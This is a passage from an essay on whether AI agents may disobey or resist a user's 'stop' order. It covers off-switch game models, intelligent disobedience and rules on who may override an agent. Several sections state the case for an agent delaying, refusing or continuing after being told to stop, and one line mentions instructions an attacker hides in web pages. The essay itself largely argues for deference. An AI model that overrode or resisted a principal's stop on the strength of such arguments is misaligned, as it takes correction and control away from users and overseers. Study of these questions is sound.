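The usual model for this view is the guide dog. Trainers teach guide dogs to stay put if a blind handler tells them to cross the road when a car is coming, which researchers call intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI agents need the same ability because strict obedience limits how much they can contribute.

The argument is strongest when the agent knows something the user doesn't and both want the same result. A guide dog's handler wants to reach the other side of the street alive, so the dog serves her goal by ignoring a command to cross when it isn't safe.

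Mirsky describes five steps an agent should go through before it disobeys. In Ana's case, the agent would start with its standing goal of keeping her payments in order, then consider her instruction to cancel this one. It would then infer her plan, which is probably to avoid paying twice, and check whether cancelling fits that plan and the standing goal. It doesn't, so the last step is mediation, in which the agent may suggest an alternative, ask what she meant or, if necessary to prevent harm, override her. Inferring her plan is the least reliable step, because Ana may have decided to pay from another account.

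*R-HTN* (2026) presents a planning system that can refuse commands. It cites a 2015 account by Chaleff that describes the guide dog's behaviour as "pause and assess". The assessment needs clear priorities, but the planner currently picks arbitrarily when two of its own directives conflict.

The dog disobeys by standing still, but an agent that disobeys an order to stop carries on acting. The analogy therefore supports an agent that declines to send Ana's money much better than one that sends it after she has said no.

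A closer comparison is a handler who says "stop" in the middle of the road, where obeying at once is dangerous. Stopping a delegated task partway can also do harm. Suppose Ana's agent is switching her home insurance. It has cancelled the old policy and is about to buy the new one when she tells it to stop. Stopping then would leave her uninsured, whereas she would be covered if the agent had never started or if it finished the switch.

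This is the best case for letting an agent do something other than stop immediately, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. Ana may have noticed that the new policy excludes floods, in which case the agent should try to reinstate the old one.

### From a warning to a refusal

An agent can respond to a doubtful stop in at least five ways.

| Response | What the agent does about the insurance | When the stop takes effect |
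|---|---|---|
| Warning | Stops, and tells Ana that she now has no cover | At once |
| Asking for confirmation | Holds the purchase and asks whether she meant to stop here | At once, unless her answer lifts it |
| Proposing a safe stopping point | Holds the purchase and offers to restore the old policy or buy the new one before it ends the task | At once, apart from any further step she approves |
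| Delay | Keeps working for a few more minutes | Later, without her consent |
| Refusal | Buys the new policy anyway | Never |

The first three leave the decision with Ana and fit a human agent's legal duties to obey and to pass on relevant facts. But if the agent asks a question and keeps working until she answers, it is delaying the override.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues think a machine that refuses must justify its refusal, and that people must be able to overrule it in at least some cases. A user could overrule a refusal that protects only herself, but not one that protects other people, because they haven't agreed to the risk. She could also overrule a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds if she understands which rule she would be breaking and accepts liability. In one of their examples, a passenger who needs to reach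 a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

By this standard, Ana may insist on going uninsured. But Slavkovik and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about danger to the user. When they discuss the guide dog, they write that the human should have no choice if complying would directly cause serious harm to the user or someone else. Later they say the user can overrule a refusal meant to protect her, which fits better with her right to make bad decisions.

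Mirsky goes further in some examples, such as a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But the user may be a lawyer who chose that wording deliberately. The example also conflicts with Mirsky's statement that, for a tool at this level of autonomy, the user decides whether to accept a correction.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* why an agent would let anyone switch it off, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. They answer that it should if it wants what is best for the user but isn't sure what that is.

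In their game, the agent has three options. It can act at once and bypass the user, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent waits, a user who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. With such a user, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

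Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and lets a bad one through with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the agent should leave the decision to the user even if she gets it wrong four times in ten.

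Assuming that users err at a fixed rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who errs mostly when little depends on the decision, so the errors do less damage. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Waiting is clearly wrong there, and the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows its task and the child can't judge whether the car is doing it.

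The toddler shows that an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. Keeping the payoffs at +10 and −20, the effect is large:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless user | Deferring is better if the user errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

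An agent that is 95% confident would therefore bypass a user who errs one time in ten. If the true probability is only 70%, the agent gets an average payoff of 1 by acting when it could have had 5.7 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which an agent that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

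The game also gives being switched off a value of 0, which is wrong for a half-finished job. If stopping now would leave the user 15 worse off, as it might when she has no insurance, deferring is worth 2.5 − 19e. Deferring then beats acting only if she errs less than about 8% of the time, compared with 46% when being switched off is worth 0. These figures illustrate the guide-dog argument. They don't imply that the agent should ignore the stop, because a less harmful way of stopping would restore the case for deferring.

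### Orders from people who make mistakes

The off-switch game takes the agent's uncertainty as given. In practice, an agent has to learn what someone wants, partly from her orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that does this while deciding whether to follow each order. They proved that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers her preferences and acts on them will do better than one that always obeys, though it must sometimes disobey to do so.

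The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what the person might care about. Milli and colleagues used simulated people and choices to test what happens when that model is wrong. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a blindly obedient one. When the model left out considerations that mattered, the robot disobeyed too much and could do worse than the obedient one.

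Suppose Ana's agent compares insurers only on price and cover, but she wants to stay with one that handled a burglary claim well. If she orders the agent to stop switching her to another insurer, it will judge the order to be a mistake because it doesn't consider how well insurers handle claims. It then disobeys her because it has misunderstood what she wants.

Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robot whose model was missing considerations and did no lasting harm to the one with a good model. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

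### Agents that know things the user doesn't

In the original game, the user knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, written for one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

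| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This policy is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code, which can crash version 1.0. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best agent sometimes acts without asking.

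This example supports bypassing the user only if the agent can't tell her which code it has. If it can, she runs the code only when it matches her system, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less reliable, and letting the two exchange a limited message can make the best agent defer less often. Giving the user more information can have the same effect.

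The guide dog is a poor model for most AI agents here. The dog has to refuse because it can't explain that a silent electric car is coming from the left. Ana's agent can tell her that last month's payment was for a different tax period, and then she has all the relevant information it has. A warning is therefore enough when the agent can state what it knows in time for her to use it. The case for delay or refusal is stronger when it can't, for instance because the harm would happen within seconds.

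*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) shows how refusals can go wrong even when each one is justified. In its model, a handler proposes moves and a guide either obeys or blocks them. The guide gains a point for blocking a harmful move, loses one for blocking a harmless move, and gains nothing for reaching the goal. In some situations, which the paper calls "safety traps", no available move leads to the goal, and the guide can keep blocking harmful moves and collecting points forever.

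They show that if a safe route exists from the start, a guide and handler who both play optimally will reach the goal. But they assume that the handler can recognise a move that completes the journey, that the guide never misjudges a danger, and that the surroundings don't change. They acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes, which makes a trap more dangerous. A developer who rewarded an agent only for catching Ana's errors might likewise get one that protects her from every mistake but never finishes switching her insurance.

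### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can intervene to correct an action only if the agent asks and she is overseeing at that step. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to seek oversight voluntarily, so their results don't show how an agent would respond to a stop it hadn't asked for.

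One paper proves that, under certain conditions, if an agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human can't be worse off. One condition is that the agent's and the human's incentives rise and fall together. Another is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but then the guarantee is true almost by definition.

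They also prove a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to future rewards. If γ is 0.99 and κ is one cent, the loss is at most $4.

In one test, the overseer could recognise danger on a simple map but could not plan a route, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair still reached the goal without entering any dangerous squares. So a user's corrections may help even if she is no better than her agent at the task.

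The main test used 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This is encouraging, but a second language model played the human, and the researchers had specified in advance which steps were risky. An agent that learns to recognise those steps may not recognise when a tired user stops it by mistake.

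Shutting the agent down can also ruin the task. Overman and Bayati's limit on lost performance applies when the overseer substitutes a safe action that is nearly as good. If she shuts the agent down instead, the limit applies only when shutdown is nearly the best choice, and it isn't when her insurance has just lapsed.

### What developers ask of a model told to stop

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge of them to correct, retrain or shut them down. A model may object openly and may decline, as a conscientious objector, to take part in something it judges seriously unethical. But it may not lie, sabotage its work or resist a shutdown to get its way.

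Anthropic wants this commitment because training is imperfect, and a model could end up with bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. It wants the commitment to hold even when the model is confident, and even when the model is right, because people can't yet check whether its confidence is justified. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an agent defers only because it is unsure, so it has less reason to defer as its confidence grows.

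OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. If a user's direction seems to conflict with her broader aims, the model should briefly point this out and then respect her decision. In the case of Ana's tax payment, the agent would warn her and then comply. Neither company's position prevents an agent from also proposing a safer place to stop.

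### Who checks the agent's confidence

The main reply to this view is that overrides exist partly to check an agent's confidence that the user is wrong. An agent will think a correct stop is a mistake if it has misread its instructions, overlooked something its user cares about, or is following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

In the off-switch example, an overconfident agent can carry on when it should stop. Suppose the user errs one time in ten and has just said "stop". An agent that was 95% sure the action was good should lower its estimate to about 68%, because the user is usually right. Carrying on would still look slightly better than stopping, by about 0.4 on average. But if the agent should have been only 70% sure to begin with, the correct estimate after the stop is about 21%, and carrying on loses almost 14 on average. The agent can't tell these cases apart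 from its own confidence, because it was 95% sure in both.

A warning is much less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the agent stops and explains why it thinks she is mistaken, and she repeats the instruction. If her two answers are independent, even the agent that started out 95% sure the action was good should now be only 19% sure, so it has no reason to resist. Her answers won't be fully independent if the same confusion caused both, but the explanation gives her a chance to clear it up.

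Defenders can point out that handlers trust guide dogs with their lives even though the dogs' judgment is fallible too, but trainers teach and test the dogs for a narrow set of hazards. Mirsky similarly observes that the machines that take control from people today are mostly used for navigation, where the goals are clear, the rules are well defined and the sensors are reliable. Ana's reasons for stopping a payment are much harder to detect than an approaching car.

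Mirsky also recommends starting with settings where the agent and the user share the same goals, defining clearly when the agent may act alone, and leaving ultimate control with human designers. The ability to disobey also creates a security risk. An attacker who persuaded Ana's agent that her stop was a mistake could keep a fraudulent transfer going.

Some delay is defensible if it doesn't depend on whether the agent agrees with the user's decision. Ana could agree in advance that "stop" means finishing the current step within thirty seconds, and have a second control that halts everything at once. Ordering the steps carefully can often make even that delay unnecessary. If the agent had bought the new insurance policy before cancelling the old one, Ana would have been covered whenever she stopped it.

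## How delegated agency differs from patient autonomy, and who may intervene

Ana can choose what "stop" means because the agent's authority comes from her. A patient's authority over her own treatment doesn't come from anyone else, and her doctors can't take it away just because they think she is using it badly. So in a comparison with medicine, Ana is like the patient, and her agent is more like a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who can't.

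| | Capable patient | Surrogate | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the authority comes from | It is her own | The patient's choice of surrogate, or the law if she chose nobody | The user's mandate |
| Whose interests count | Hers, as she sees them | The patient's | The user's, within the rights of other people |
| Who must justify an override | Anyone who overrules her | Anyone other than the patient | Anyone other than the user |
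| What doubt implies | Others presume that she can decide | Others look for better evidence of what she would want | The user may stop it; how cautious to be depends on the stakes |
| Whether anyone can withdraw the authority | No, though a finding of incapacity moves the decision to someone else | Yes: the patient while she has capacity, and usually a court after that | Yes: the user, at any time |

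Doctors who are unsure whether a patient has capacity must still presume that she does, because taking the decision away from her without good grounds would wrong her. Ana owes her agent no such presumption when she is unsure whether it has understood her. Stopping it may be unwise, as with the tax payment, but only because of what she or someone else would lose.

### The same override by different people

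If a patient who is capable of deciding refuses an amputation and surgeons remove her foot anyway, they wrong her, even if the operation saves her life, because the decision was hers. An AI agent has no comparable claim to its decisions, so Ana wrongs no one when she cancels a transfer her agent is making for her. But if somebody else cancels the transfer, they may wrong Ana, because they interfere with a decision she was carrying out through the agent.

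How much justification an override needs therefore depends on who makes it. Suppose Ana, her bank and her brother each want to stop the $4,000 transfer. Ana needs no reason. The bank would be keeping her from her own money, so it owes her a good reason, such as evidence that the payee is a fraudster. Her brother has guessed her password and thinks she is wasting her savings. Even if he is right, he wrongs her by cancelling the transfer.

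If the $4,000 is a plumber's overdue pay, Ana wrongs him by not paying it. She would wrong him just as much if she had no agent, because his complaint is about the debt.

An outsider can sometimes stop an agent without wronging its user. If an agent starts deleting emails when its user asked only for suggestions, a colleague who stops it isn't obstructing any decision she made. The colleague needs evidence that the agent has gone beyond what she authorized, and should ask her first if there is time.

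On this account, Ana may always override her agent, so the sliding scale has a smaller role. It can still help her decide when she should override the agent, through the intervention threshold.

For an outsider, the calculation needs another term. Stopping a right action costs Ana c, and it also interferes with her decision without her consent. If w is the weight of that interference in the same units, an outsider should stop the action only when

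p > (c + w) / (c + w + h)

With c at $40 and h at $4,000, Ana's own threshold for the transfer is about 1%. If interference by the bank adds a further $400 (w), the bank's threshold is about 10%. If the transfer is instead for $40,000, and w rises to $4,000 because the decision matters more to her, Ana's threshold falls to about 0.1%, but the bank's falls only to about 9%. So if interference becomes more serious as the stakes rise, higher stakes hardly make it more acceptable for an outsider to act on a faint suspicion.

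These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure w. Someone who sees nothing wrong with interference would set w at zero and give the bank the same threshold as Ana. But p is the probability that Ana wouldn't want the transfer if she knew the facts. If she knows them and has confirmed the payment, p is close to zero, so the bank can't justify a block by calling the payment foolish.

### What surrogates may decide

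A surrogate should first follow any instructions the patient left. If none covers the case, the usual standard is substituted judgement, or choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient for that, the surrogate falls back on the patient's best interests, or what would do the most good for someone in that condition. Suppose an unconscious man needs a blood transfusion that his religion forbids, and his daughter doesn't share his faith. Under substituted judgement, she should refuse the transfusion if he would have refused it, though a judgement of his best interests alone might favour accepting it.

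When Ana is asleep, her agent should apply something like substituted judgement, since a human agent would have to act on what he reasonably believes she wants. It would overstep if it skipped her wishes and acted on her best interests, for example by moving her savings out of her sister's credit union because another account pays more. Its guesses also deserve less weight than a surrogate's, because it can usually ask Ana in the morning, whereas the daughter can't ask her unconscious father.

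Doctors can object to a surrogate's decision if the surrogate ignores what the patient is known to have wanted, stands to gain from her death, or makes a choice that neither her values nor her interests could support. They can take unresolved disputes to an ethics committee or a court. The rules vary from place to place. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) report in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that doctors in the country where the researchers worked need not follow even a legally appointed surrogate on resuscitation, but must consider the patient's best interests. They also cite research in which surrogates misstated patients' wishes in about a third of cases, which is a good reason to let doctors question surrogates' decisions.

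But accuracy isn't the only reason to respect a surrogate's decision. Some ethicists have proposed an algorithm, the patient preference predictor, to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have preferred. Um's commentary on that proposal, *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, argues that a patient who appoints a surrogate entrusts her with responsibility for the decision, so following her decision respects the patient's autonomy in a way that following a prediction can't, however accurate it is.

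If this argument applies to AI agents, a bank couldn't justify overruling Ana's agent merely by showing that the bank's software predicts her wishes better, because Ana chose the agent. The argument applies only partly, though, because Um has in mind people the patient loves and shares her life with, while Ana may have picked her agent because it came with her phone.

### Does blocking an agent block its user?

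Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, criticise websites that block AI agents by comparing the agents to surrogates. A surrogate exercises the patient's authority in a situation she can't deal with alone, so blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient. They think an AI agent is similar in structure. If Ana may log in to a hotel's site and book a room, her agent claims no new right by booking it for her, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The hotel shouldn't turn her away for using an agent any more than for using an unusual browser.

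Pattison and colleagues argue that even if a newspaper can forbid Ana to share her subscription with a friend, it doesn't follow that it can forbid her to share it with an agent. They reason that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, whereas software would never have bought one.

That is true of the software, but the company that supplies it may benefit. An agent that reads the news for Ana could also copy the articles to train the company's next model. Pattison and colleagues count this as a breach of the agent's mandate and would let the newspaper block it. They would also require agents to identify themselves and their users, so that such abuse is easier to detect. Where a site allows anonymous visits, the agent would only have to show that a user had authorised it.

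The parallel is also weaker because an unconscious patient can act only through her surrogate, while Ana can usually open the hotel's site and book the room herself. If the site blocks her agent, she loses time but can still choose. Blocking the agent comes much closer to blocking Ana when she is asleep and the tax is due at midnight, or when she has a disability that makes the site hard to use. Doctors may challenge a surrogate, so the parallel supports only a presumption in the agent's favour, which is all Pattison and colleagues claim.

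### Instructions meant to bind one's later self

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can listen to the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Similarly, Ana might tell her agent on Sunday not to pay a betting site the following Saturday night, whatever she says then, but tell it to pay when Saturday night comes.

If a user gives an agent an instruction on Sunday and a conflicting one the following Saturday, agency law requires the agent to follow the later one, whatever she promised on Sunday. That seems to defeat the purpose of Sunday's instruction, which she gave because she expected to judge badly on Saturday.

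It matters whether a user has told the agent to refrain from something or to do something. If she has told it not to pay a betting site and it later refuses her request to do so, her money stays where it is and she can still place the bet herself. But she might have told it to move $500 a month into a pension fund, even if she later orders it to stop. If it continues after she says "stop", it is spending her money on authority she has withdrawn. Anyone who accepts her right to override the agent should reject that arrangement, at least while she has decision-making capacity.

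For the betting site, she could agree that lifting the ban takes 24 hours. The delay protects her from a Saturday impulse but still lets her end the ban if her change of mind lasts. If she wants a stronger safeguard, she can put a friend in charge of lifting the ban and so give him standing to refuse her.

Similarly, in medicine, some people with recurring psychosis sign statements asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The statement has force because the patient will probably lack the capacity to refuse by then. Ana is tempted on a Saturday night, which is different from lacking capacity.

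### When the user can no longer decide

Suppose Ana's aunt has dementia, and her agent still pays her bills and sends $200 a month to a charity she no longer remembers. The aunt can't supervise the agent, so someone else may need to.

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises a human agent to manage her affairs. Utah Code's *Judicial relief* section lists who may ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including the principal's spouse, descendants and likely heirs, and anyone with a guardian's authority over her affairs. It also lists welfare agencies, caregivers and others who can show sufficient interest in her welfare, which may well cover a niece. But if the principal asks the court to dismiss the case, it must do so unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority.

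So if the aunt still has capacity, she can end the case even if the donations are unwise. If she doesn't, the court can review what the agent has been doing. This fits the argument about who must justify an override, because outsiders gain standing when the principal can no longer exercise her own.

A capable principal can still be controlled by someone else, so Michigan law lets a court keep the case open if the request to dismiss it results from undue influence, fraud or duress. That would help if a swindler were coaching the aunt to defend payments to him. These statutes are written for human agents, and a court that wanted to stop an AI agent's payments would have to issue its order to a person or company able to stop them.

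The sliding scale can again be used for its original purpose here, because the aunt's capacity is now in question. She may have the capacity to cancel a donation but not to cancel her care-home fees. Her agent shouldn't decide whether she has that capacity. It sees only her messages and payments, and an agent that could declare its user incapable could easily get around any order to stop. While she is well, she could instruct the agent to obey her but alert her niece whenever she cancels something important, and to require her niece's agreement before cancelling the care-home fees.

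### AI proxies for medical decisions

An AI agent could also become the surrogate. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions once they lose capacity. These include personal AI companions and chatbots with no training on the patient's values. A chatbot of the second kind would have little basis for substituted judgement, so it would have to decide according to the patient's best interests, which her doctors can assess without it.

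Sim and colleagues tested a chatbot of the first kind by asking 15 people aged 40 or over to train a prototype, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants then worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. They agreed with the prototype 86.7% of the time. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them, so for some people the alternative to a chatbot may be a stranger.

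The chatbot's results don't show that it does better than human surrogates, who get about a third of decisions wrong. The participants had told the prototype their preferences at the start of each round, whereas a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. They were also conscious and could correct it, while an AI proxy would have to represent someone who can't, possibly long after she last updated it. Sim and colleagues note that many people don't know they can revise their existing care plans, and a chatbot's record of their wishes could go out of date in the same way.

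The larger difficulty is that a patient who has lost capacity can't override her own agent. Some participants wanted a human to approve the AI proxy's decisions, but that leaves open what the human may refuse. If a doctor can reject a decision without giving a reason, it has no more authority than a note in her file, but if nobody can reject it, a software error could kill the patient. The rule for human surrogates seems the best guide. The patient would name someone in advance to check the proxy's decisions, and that person could override them only by giving reasons based on her wishes or, if nobody knows those, her interests.

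### An agent with moral status of its own

If a future agent were sentient, Ana might be able to wrong it. Some critics of AI rights worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even a right to continue existing would not prevent this.

Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill switch. An off-switch suspends the system but keeps its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so someone can restart it. A kill switch destroys the system. The law already allows reversible restrictions on people's liberty for the sake of public safety, such as quarantine and pre-trial detention, subject to fair procedures. They think US law could treat a mandatory off-switch the same way, with regular safety reviews. They don't claim that current language models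 qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

Their argument covers dangerous systems, and an agent that books hotels endangers nobody. Quarantine law would hardly justify suspending a person over a changed hotel booking, but Ana can cancel the booking without suspending the agent. She may also tell a human assistant not to book the room, even though he has full moral status, because he has no rights over her travel plans. Moral status might oblige her to treat an agent decently, and might require a hearing before anyone suspended it for long, but it wouldn't give the agent a say in how she spends her money.

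### Harm to others and protection from oneself

People other than the user may want to stop an agent to protect someone else or to protect the user from her own choice. The first reason is much stronger. A user can't authorise an agent to do what she has no right to do herself, so if Ana tells her agent to post false reviews of a rival hotel, the hotel doesn't have to respect that instruction. But she may choose an action that harms only her, and an outsider who stops it is overriding her decision, which doctors may do only when a patient lacks capacity.

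In many cases, nobody knows whether the user understands the facts. John Stuart Mill thought an official could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A bank can justify holding Ana's transfer for an hour in the same way if the payee's account has just appeared on a fraud list. If she still wants to pay after the bank has told her, that justification no longer applies, and the bank would need another reason to hold the transfer, such as a law against funding criminals.

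#### The provider

The company that runs an agent can usually shut it down, even though only the user can give or revoke its mandate. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes revoking the mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for the user, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Ferreira thinks every agent should have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down, whoever holds the mandate.

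Having the switch doesn't settle when the provider may use it. If an update makes the agent pay every bill twice, the provider can suspend payments for all its users at once without overruling them, because none of them asked to pay twice. It should warn them, since some will have a bill due that night. But if the agent works properly and the provider stops it from making a risky investment that Ana understands and wants, the provider is substituting its judgement for hers.

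A provider may still decline to offer an agent that makes investments. Ana then knows from the start that she must use another service or invest the money herself. She is much freer than she would be if an agent accepted the job and then abandoned it halfway because the company disapproved.

#### The platform

When outsiders stop an agent that is working as its user intended, they most often do so on a website or app. Under the three-part test that Pattison and colleagues propose, a platform may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, with evidence from past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must serve its stated aim and be the mildest measure that can achieve it, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

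Platforms have reported, for example, that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. A hotel site with that problem has a legitimate reason to act. Banning all agents would meet the first condition because it would relieve the site's servers. It would probably fail the second, because the site could instead limit how many requests each agent makes per minute.

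Pattison and colleagues also count preventing fraud, protecting other people's privacy, and stopping an agent from doing something that would be illegal for its user as legitimate reasons to intervene. They would let some places, such as a support group for humans, exclude agents altogether, but only as an exception that needs its own justification. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, and the site banned it after volunteers flagged it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check articles.

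Pattison and colleagues would not let a platform block agents to lock in its customers' data, to protect its own AI assistant from competition, or because of harms it only imagines. They suspect that protecting advertising income is also an illegitimate reason, because the law lets people use ad blockers. This is the least convincing part of their list, since a small publisher that depends on advertising suffers a real loss if agents replace most of its readers. Charging each agent a small fee would address that loss with less restriction than a ban, and Pattison and colleagues expect such payments to become practical.

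They also want platforms to disclose how they treat agents. If a site secretly slows Ana's agent down, she may miss a room that she could have booked herself had she known.

These are proposals, and US law currently gives platforms much more freedom. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and Pattison and colleagues see in the case an emerging standard that requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. That standard would let Amazon refuse an agent without showing any harm. People who act under a power of attorney can face similar refusals, but the Michigan statute lets the principal or her agent ask a court to review the conduct of whoever was asked to accept the document.

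Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, look for a rule between a platform veto and an unconditional right to delegate. They model a user, an agent provider and a platform that each invest in making delegation work before bargaining over the gains. If the platform can block agents at will, the user and provider invest too little, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a larger share. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm would fall on others.

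Under the paper's preferred arrangement, a platform may refuse an agent that fails certain standards, but it can't refuse one that meets them just for being automated. The standards include clear authorisation, an audit trail, limits on traffic and a way for the user to revoke access. The paper's simulations illustrate the argument with chosen values and aren't estimates of any real dispute.

Zhang and Xu's version gives the agent's provider the first burden of proof and the platform the second, whereas Pattison and colleagues put most of it on the platform. Zhang and Xu's approach suits payments, where one unsafe agent can do a lot of damage. Certification seems excessive for reading a public web page. It might also exclude an agent that Ana runs on her own computer, if no company is willing to pay for the tests.

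#### People the action affects

Someone who would be harmed by an action doesn't have to show that stopping it would benefit the user. If Ana's agent is about to email a file containing her clients' details, the clients can object on their own behalf, and her approval of the message doesn't answer their objection.

Third parties have less standing to intervene than the user does. A restaurant that receives forty reservations from her agent can refuse them and block the agent from its booking system. It may not enter her account and shut the agent down, since that would also stop the tax payment the agent is handling for her.

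Physical danger justifies more intervention by people other than the user. A child alone in a house with an overheating oven should be able to cut the oven's power without an account or a password. Designers can make such a stop safer by limiting it to the dangerous device, so that a prankster or impostor can't use it to take over anything else.

A business may also be unsure whether an agent has the authority it claims. D.C. and Utah law both let a person who is asked to accept a power of attorney take the matter to court. With an AI agent, the business can often get an answer sooner by messaging the user. Holding the action while it waits is easy to justify if the delay does the user little harm.

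#### Public authorities and Article 14

Public authorities can override an agent on behalf of people who have no control over it. In the European Union, the main rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

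Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, so the stakes matter here too. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
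- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last requirement addresses half-finished work. A button that stopped the agent while Ana was between two insurance policies arguably wouldn't leave it in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

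Article 14 doesn't set a threshold for using any of these powers. It gives them to people chosen by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so it doesn't let a job applicant override the software's decision to reject them.

Ana probably gets none either. According to the European Commission, an AI agent has to meet the high-risk requirements only if it is classified as a high-risk system, and an assistant that books hotels and pays bills is unlikely to be. The definition of a deployer on its *Article 3* page also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity. Ana's right to stop her own agent has to come from agency law, her contract with the provider and the way the provider builds the product.

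Nor does Article 14 apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

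Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same regulation lets the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, order the companies it supervises to correct a breach of the Act, and fine them if they don't. Before it finds a breach, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and respect the company's right to defend itself. It must then publish its decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. Unlike Ana, who can stop her agent without giving a reason, a regulator has to put its reasons in writing and may have to defend them in court.

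## Whether overrides improve results

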